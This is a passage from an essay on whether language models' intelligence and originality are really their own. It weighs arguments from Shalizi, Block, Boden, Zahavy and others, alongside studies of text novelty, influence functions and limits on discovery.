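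The point about vectors is true only of the first step. As Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, older systems had one fixed vector for each word, so they could not separate the bank of a river from a bank that lends money. In a transformer, attention combines each word with those around it, so "bat" soon has different vectors in a story about caves and a story about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors could be interpreted in many ways. Separating the two uses of "bat" does not by itself make one of them refer to animals.

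Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) reply that a speaker can borrow reference from a community. In their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it, and Lucy has heard nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she still says something false about Peano. A model's training text likewise consists of words that people have used meaningfully, so perhaps the model's words can refer in the same way.

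Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Lucy refers to Peano, but not that contact with a community is enough for reference. They cite Saul Kripke's view that a person who hears a name must intend to use it for the same individual as the speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention required must be very slight, since most speakers could not describe it, and that nobody has shown that models lack it.

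Even if the semantic claim is true, it doesn't show that a model's problem-solving is borrowed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs, and they cite ChatGPT for the average height of five-year-old boys. If a model's proof means nothing until a mathematician reads it, the mathematician supplies the meaning of the symbols, but not the steps that make the proof valid.

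### Models as cultural technologies

The most developed defence of the attributive claim is the view that language models are cultural technologies. Yiu and colleagues compare them with writing, print, libraries and internet search, all of which give people access to what others have learned. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large models are a new technology of this kind and not primarily intelligent agents.

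In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) compares models to the card catalogues that once helped readers find books. When someone asks a chatbot for a job application letter, he writes, the system connects the applicant with the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier letters. He thinks fearing that a model will become uncontrollable makes as little sense as fearing that a card catalogue will.

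Shalizi also uses Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect. Intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with them unless they record its results. Intellect is the shared store of those results, such as the alphabet, methods of argument and standard forms of writing. He thinks that models give people access to intellect, not to intelligence.

In a March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi argued that generative AI is mechanised tradition, because it retrieves and combines information by following formulas, and formulas are traditional. He added that human culture is also fairly formulaic, "and that is OK".

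People also work with inherited formulas, such as the standard structure of scientific papers and the stock phrases of oral poetry, so using formulas cannot be what makes a model's work derivative. Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines* goes further. According to Farrell's summary in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Programmable Mutter), much of what we consider human already comes from impersonal systems such as language, so there is no purely human original for a model to copy.

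Shalizi's argument therefore depends on Barzun's distinction, and on whether models have only stored intellect. He denies that they reason or plan. The comparison with a catalogue works well for the application letter, because earlier letters already contain nearly everything the applicant needs. But it works poorly for the unit-distance disproof, because a catalogue can only direct readers to existing books and nobody had written the disproof before. In 2025 Shalizi said he had no idea what feats beyond the reach of individual minds large models might achieve, and that perhaps we would find out; the disproof may be one such feat.

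A cultural technology can also do more than pass things on. Underwood points out that writing began as a record of speech but later made possible forms that speech could not support, such as the scientific paper and the index. Even so, the people who wrote the papers deserve the credit for them, rather than the technology of writing, because credit depends on who or what did the work of reaching the result.

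### Block's look-up-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in 1981. A large team of researchers spends a very long time writing down a good answer to everything anyone could ask. A machine stores the answers and looks up the right one. It could converse as well as a person, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

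In the comments under the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the credit to the people who programmed such a table. He also argues that good answers should persuade us less when they come from a computer. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should be more careful after learning that the shop also sells convincing imitations.

The attributive claim is easy to assess for Block's machine, because the researchers solved every problem before anyone asked the question. If a language model worked the same way, its intelligence would belong entirely to other people. Millière and Buckner suggest treating this possibility as the null hypothesis, the default explanation that evidence has to overturn. They accept that a model may produce some answers this way, like a student copying from an exam's answer key.

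A language model cannot look up all its answers in a stored table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible prompts of 18 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those prompts are nonsense, but even the text that people have already written is far too large for a model to store. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because the table is only meant to show that an unintelligent system could give good answers.

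He is right that the table refutes any definition of intelligence based on answers alone. Size still matters to how an actual model works, because a system too small to contain the answers must produce many of them in some other way. Induction heads, for example, copy patterns from the prompt. Millière and Buckner conclude that models can blend patterns from their training data flexibly enough to produce new text, so they are more than look-up tables. The next section discusses whether such blending can be original.

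The credit therefore varies from one output to another. When a model recites a poem, all the credit for the poem belongs to the poet. When it solves a new problem with known methods, the people who developed the methods deserve credit for them, but the model chose which ones to use and worked out how to combine them, unless the person who wrote the prompt did this.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models already have general intelligence, which they defined as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They argued that we should judge machines by their behaviour because we call other people intelligent without looking inside their heads.

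The four, who work at UC San Diego, sorted the evidence into three levels. Erika Johnson, also of UC San Diego, describes the levels as ordinary conversation, expert performance across several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. According to the article, leading models have reached the first two, and few people ever reach the third. For conversation, Johnson cites a test in which judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

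Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in a letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and published a longer version as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, for instance, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

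They also describe a study in which people and models judged how reliable news sources were. The verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back or express doubt, while models tended to give confident verdicts. This is good behavioural evidence that people and models judge differently. Matching answers on one test can hide such a difference, but the researchers found it by testing cases in which the two processes would lead to different responses.

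Marcus and his co-authors would require a general intelligence to perform robustly in many environments, generalise reliably to new situations, and pursue goals without constant human help. Gilestro asks sceptics to set a standard in advance that a test could show had been met, and that they would also apply to people or animals. Marcus and his co-authors have given such a standard, so their position is open to evidence. But a system could fall short of general intelligence and still deserve credit for a particular solution, just as a person can be good at only one thing.

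Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replies that the comparison between people and models is uneven because only the human mind is a black box. We know that models work by statistically predicting tokens, and he thinks this explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. He would consider a machine intelligent only if it behaved in ways that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

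A machine that its builders completely understood could not meet that requirement, however capable it was. Vannacci exempts people because the concept of intelligence comes from human intelligence, but he then has no way to recognise intelligence in anything else that we fully understand.

The known mechanism also explains less than he suggests. Lin accepts that "next-token predictor" accurately describes a model's basic operation, but considers it misleading as a complete account. For example, among the small transformers that learned to copy repeated segments, some learned a general rule and others only memorised the segments. Both kinds predicted the next token, so that description could not be used to identify which had learned the rule.

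## Whether recombining known ideas can be original

Whether a model's work is new is a separate question from who deserves credit for it. In her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*, the philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She also distinguished ideas by whom they are new to and by how people reach them.

### Boden's kinds of creativity

An idea can be new to the person who has it or new to history. As a young man in India, Srinivasa Ramanujan taught himself mathematics largely from an outdated textbook. European mathematicians had already proved many of the theorems he found, so those were new only to him, but others were new to everyone. His thinking may have been just as creative in both cases, because whether someone else had already proved a theorem didn't affect how he found it.

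Researchers can often establish more easily that a language model's result is new to history than that it is new to the model. Mathematicians can confirm that nobody had disproved the unit-distance conjecture before. To show that an idea is new to a model, researchers would have to search its training text for that idea in any wording, which is rarely possible with a commercial model.

Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea:

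- **Combining** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Johannes Gutenberg's printing press joined cast metal type to the screw press, which people already used to make wine.
- **Exploring** finds new possibilities within accepted rules. In *The Well-Tempered Clavier*, Bach wrote a prelude and fugue in every major and minor key.
- **Transforming** changes the rules, so that people can have ideas the old rules did not allow. In Euclid's geometry, only one line through a given point is parallel to a given line. Around 1830, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently developed a geometry with infinitely many.

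The boundary between exploring and transforming depends on how we describe the rules. Lobachevsky's geometry is impossible under Euclid's rules, but it is one possibility in the space of all consistent sets of axioms. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that transforming a space of ideas amounts to exploring a larger space of possible spaces. So anyone who says that models can combine and explore but never transform has to say which rules a model cannot change.

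### Mash-ups

Jeremy Howard places models' achievements in Boden's first category at most. In March 2026, two months before the unit-distance disproof, he said, based on what mathematicians had told him, that models were solving some of Erdős's problems by mashing together closely related work, without any spark of insight.

His most specific evidence concerns the compiler that Claude wrote. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler software, told him that Claude's compiler shared a design choice with LLVM that Lattner now regards as a mistake and that appears in no other compiler. A shared unusual mistake is good evidence of copying, as when two students give the same odd wrong answer in an exam.

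Copying a design is different from combining ideas, though, and many admired human works are combinations. Charles Darwin developed the theory of natural selection by combining what he knew about variation and animal breeding with Thomas Malthus's argument that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the theory independently, also with Malthus in mind. Many other people had access to the same ideas, yet few would call the theory unoriginal.

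Much of the achievement is choosing what to combine. Five ideas can be chosen from 1,000 in about 8 trillion ways, and most of those combinations produce nothing useful. Howard's phrase "closely related" therefore matters more than "mashing together". Combining two results takes little imagination if specialists already discuss them together. It takes more if the results come from fields whose members rarely read each other's work, or if experts who knew both had missed the connection.

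This reply shows that a combination can be original, but not that any particular output is. A developer could have a model try thousands of combinations and keep whatever a proof checker accepts. The result might be new and valuable even if the model showed little judgement in finding it.

### Measuring overlap with the web

One way to look for recombination is to check how much of a text already exists elsewhere. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, did this with a measure called the Creativity Index. For a chosen length L, they calculate:

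uniqueness at L = share of words that are not part of any matching phrase of L or more words

A phrase matches if it also appears in a collection of 900 million web documents. The index adds up the uniqueness scores for a range of lengths. Suppose a ten-word sentence contains one six-word phrase from the web and no other match of five or more words. Its uniqueness is 0.4 at lengths five and six, because four of the ten words fall outside the phrase, and 1 at length seven. The total over these three lengths is 1.8, compared with 3 for a sentence with no matches.

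Lu and colleagues compared professional writing with text from models including GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat. They first removed web documents that copied or quoted the human texts. Human scores were 52% higher for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches, an average of 66%. When they also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap for novels grew to 103%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold or creative made no significant difference.

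Training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by an average of 30% when only exact matches counted, but by 9% when close paraphrases counted too. This suggests that much of the effect was on wording, perhaps because people reward a familiar style.

These results compare models only with accomplished writers. The index may also give higher scores to unusual or old-fashioned language. Classic novels scored 22% higher than popular young-adult fiction. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to complex ideas and innovative technique, but nineteenth-century phrasing would also be rare on the modern web.

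The measure is harder to apply to newer models because they train on later or private text that the web collection lacks. Lu and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's novels and human novels with text generated by three other models, and the human novels scored 30% higher. This shows that GPT-4's novels resemble other models' writing more than professional novelists' work does, but not how much GPT-4 took from human writing, since models could share habits that are uncommon among people.

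*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included the index in a wider set of tests of 17 mostly newer models. The largest models beat smaller open ones by about 15% on creative writing and logical reasoning, but had no significant advantage on divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a bottle. Novelty scores often correlated weakly or even negatively with the other scores, so a model's rank for novelty is a poor guide to its other creative abilities.

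### New wording and new ideas

To test whether unusual wording is a good sign of creativity, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions in short passages of fiction. Half the passages in the main set came from the *New Yorker* and half from two open models whose training text is public. An expression counted as creative if a writer thought it was original, made sense by itself and suited its context.

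Rare wording made a creative rating more likely, but even among the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording, about 91% of ratings were not creative. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 described someone praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which failed because it didn't suit the context. About a quarter of the creative expressions had more common wording than average, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story.

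In the open models' writing, rarer wording was less likely to suit its context, while human writing showed no such effect. The follow-up also found that the odds of an expression being creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human writers. It included only five passages from each of these two models, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

These ratings concern expressions, but the same point holds for ideas. Someone can restate Pythagoras's theorem in a new sentence without adding anything to geometry. Alfred Wegener's 1912 proposal that the continents had once been joined can be stated in ordinary words. New wording is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a new idea. A mathematical proof could have a low Creativity Index because mathematicians use many stock phrases, even if the result surprised them.

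### Tracing an output to its training documents

Influence functions estimate how much a model's output would change if one training document counted slightly more or less, so they can connect an output to a document even when the two share no words. For example, a model that predicts the average of its data would predict 3 from the readings 1, 2, 3 and 6. Removing the 6 would lower the prediction by 1, but an influence function estimates a fall of 0.75 because it treats the removal as a small adjustment. With 1,000 readings, the estimate and the exact answer would nearly agree.

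For a language model, retraining without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers approximate:

influence of document d on output y ≈ g(y) · H⁻¹ · g(d)

Here g(y) is the change to the weights that would most quickly make the output more likely, and g(d) is the same for the document. H describes how sharply the training loss responds to changes in the weights. The influence is large and positive when learning the document would also make the output more likely.

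In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic made it practical to estimate which training passages most influenced an output in models with up to 52 billion weights. In smaller models, the most influential passages often shared phrases with the output but had little to do with its meaning. In larger models, they were more often related in theme, and a passage in one language could influence an output in another, which a search for matching words would miss.

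In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues applied the method to reasoning in models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, using a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. The answers to factual questions often appeared in the most influential documents, but the answers to simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line between two points, usually did not. The influential documents for the mathematical questions instead tended to show a procedure, for example a formula or code for calculating slopes, and the same documents influenced the answers to many questions of the same type.

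The finding is evidence that the models were not retrieving stored answers to these questions. But the sample covered only a small part of the training text, so it could have missed an influential document containing an answer. The questions were also easy and could be solved by standard methods, so answering them correctly is not a sign of originality.

An influence score cannot settle whether an output is original. If we could calculate one for Darwin, Malthus's essay would probably score very high.

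### Zahavy's argument from Einstein

Some critics accept that models can combine ideas but argue that they cannot make the conceptual leap that a new theory requires. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, bases this argument on three kinds of reasoning distinguished by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce illustrated them with beans:

| Kind of reasoning | Starting points | Conclusion |
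|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white; these beans are from this bag | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag; these beans are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white; these beans are white | These beans are from this bag |

Deduction guarantees its conclusion, while abduction proposes an explanation that could be wrong. Zahavy also counts the invention of a new rule as abduction. His argument about general relativity has four premises:

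1. Induction could not have produced the theory's axioms, because Newton's laws fitted nearly all the data.
2. Deduction could not have produced them, because axioms are what deduction starts from.
3. Einstein reached them by imagining physical sensations, such as those of a person in free fall or in an accelerating lift.
4. Language models cannot simulate such sensations.

Zahavy concludes that models cannot make the leap, although he thinks a model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. According to The Decoder, he also accepts that models can do ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms.

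The third premise is the weakest, because the argument requires that the sensations were necessary, and the history shows at most that they helped. Physicists already knew that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, and experiments had confirmed that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory didn't explain this equality. A system could have learned about it by reading, and explaining it would have removed an assumption from physics. Zahavy replies that Einstein's search passed through years of complicated and incorrect equations, so a system that rewarded only simplicity might have abandoned it. That is a reason to doubt one search method, but it doesn't show that the search required a body.

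Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, argues that a good diagram can reveal a hidden connection without physical experience. In his example, a model received a figure from gravitational-wave research. It proposed that the mathematics behind the figure was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then checked that this was so. Farmer presents this single case as a counterexample to a universal claim, not as evidence of general ability. It is a weaker counterexample to Zahavy's claim, because recognising that two existing structures are equivalent doesn't require a new axiom.

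There may also be a largely deductive route to Einstein's equations. A reply to Zahavy points out that Richard Feynman later derived them this way, starting from special relativity and quantum theory. But Feynman knew the result he was trying to reach, and the quantum theory he used did not exist in 1915.

Zahavy limits the proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences. He suggests that in mathematics the leap would instead involve simulating formal systems. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) develops four routes to mathematical creativity and leaves open whether they are all abduction in Peirce's sense. The leap may not be a single ability in physics either. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) describes one response that calls for separate tests of each mechanism, and another that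 identifies giving up an existing axiom as the hardest part. The second response is close to Boden's idea of transformation.

### Whether a leap requires costly mistakes

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that models cannot make the leap, but reject Zahavy's explanation. Their example is Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in separate units of size E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. They argue as follows:

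1. Planck made this leap without imagining any physical sensation.
2. He made it because classical physics predicted that a hot object would emit infinite energy, an error too large to tolerate.
3. In general, a system can produce a new axiom only if larger errors cost it more, which creates pressure to abandon the rule responsible.
4. A language model with fixed weights uses no more energy on a wrong answer than on a right one.

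The second premise follows a popular account that historians of physics, including Helge Kragh, have rejected. Planck was responding to new measurements that contradicted an earlier radiation law, not trying to avoid a prediction of infinite energy. He found a formula that fitted the measurements and then looked for a theory to justify it. Data therefore played a larger part in his work than the argument implies.

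The third premise is weaker still. Balani and Panda define the cost as physical energy, but their evidence that mistakes had this cost is Planck's years of failed attempts and the criticism Ludwig Boltzmann faced for defending atoms. Neither shows that a scientist's brain uses more energy when a theory is further from the truth. Mistakes can also lead to revision without such a cost. During training, errors change a model's weights, and during use, a failed calculation can appear in the prompt and lead the model to try a different assumption.

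Balani and Panda also cite an experiment in which a Llama model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while the uncertainty in its predictions hardly changed. This is useful evidence that a model's uncertainty can stay low even when its accuracy drops. But the experiment concerns confidence, not energy, and they haven't tested whether a system would produce better hypotheses if its errors had harmful consequences for it.

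### Discoveries and facts seen once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit on how often models make discoveries, but does not claim that discovery is impossible. The limit is based on a statistical rule for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the records, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to an unrecorded species. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a model's training data, the source of that data probably contains many more facts that the data does not include.

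Uzunoglu and colleagues call facts seen once "monofacts". They assume that some unseen statements are plausible enough to be worth proposing, and that each of these has at most a probability β of being true. In simplified form, their bound is:

expected share of discoveries ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling error)

Calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the source's. If the monofact rate is 20%, β is one half and the two errors are negligible, discoveries can make up at most about 10% of the model's outputs. If each plausible statement has a 10% chance of being true, the model will also make nine false proposals for every discovery.

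They tested the connection by fine-tuning two open models to propose materials with particular properties. The test materials first appeared in a database after both models' knowledge cut-offs. A monofact here was a set of chemical elements that occurred in only one training example. Models trained on data with more monofacts proposed more of the test materials. This held when every training set contained the same number of different element sets, so variety alone does not explain the result. The trend disappeared after three or five passes through the data, when calibration had worsened. An experiment on DNA sequences showed the same main trend.

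If the bound is taken as a limit on conceptual leaps, its weakest premise is the definition of a discovery. A true statement counts as a discovery only if the source of the training documents could have produced it, so the theory covers new facts from that source but not ideas from outside it. The theory also treats a statement as known if the training data already settles whether it is true. Taken literally, this would exclude every theorem that follows from familiar axioms, however hard it was to find, including the unit-distance disproof.

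The bound also leaves out any evidence the model obtains after training. Laboratory tests or a proof checker could rule out most of its false proposals before it gives its final answers.
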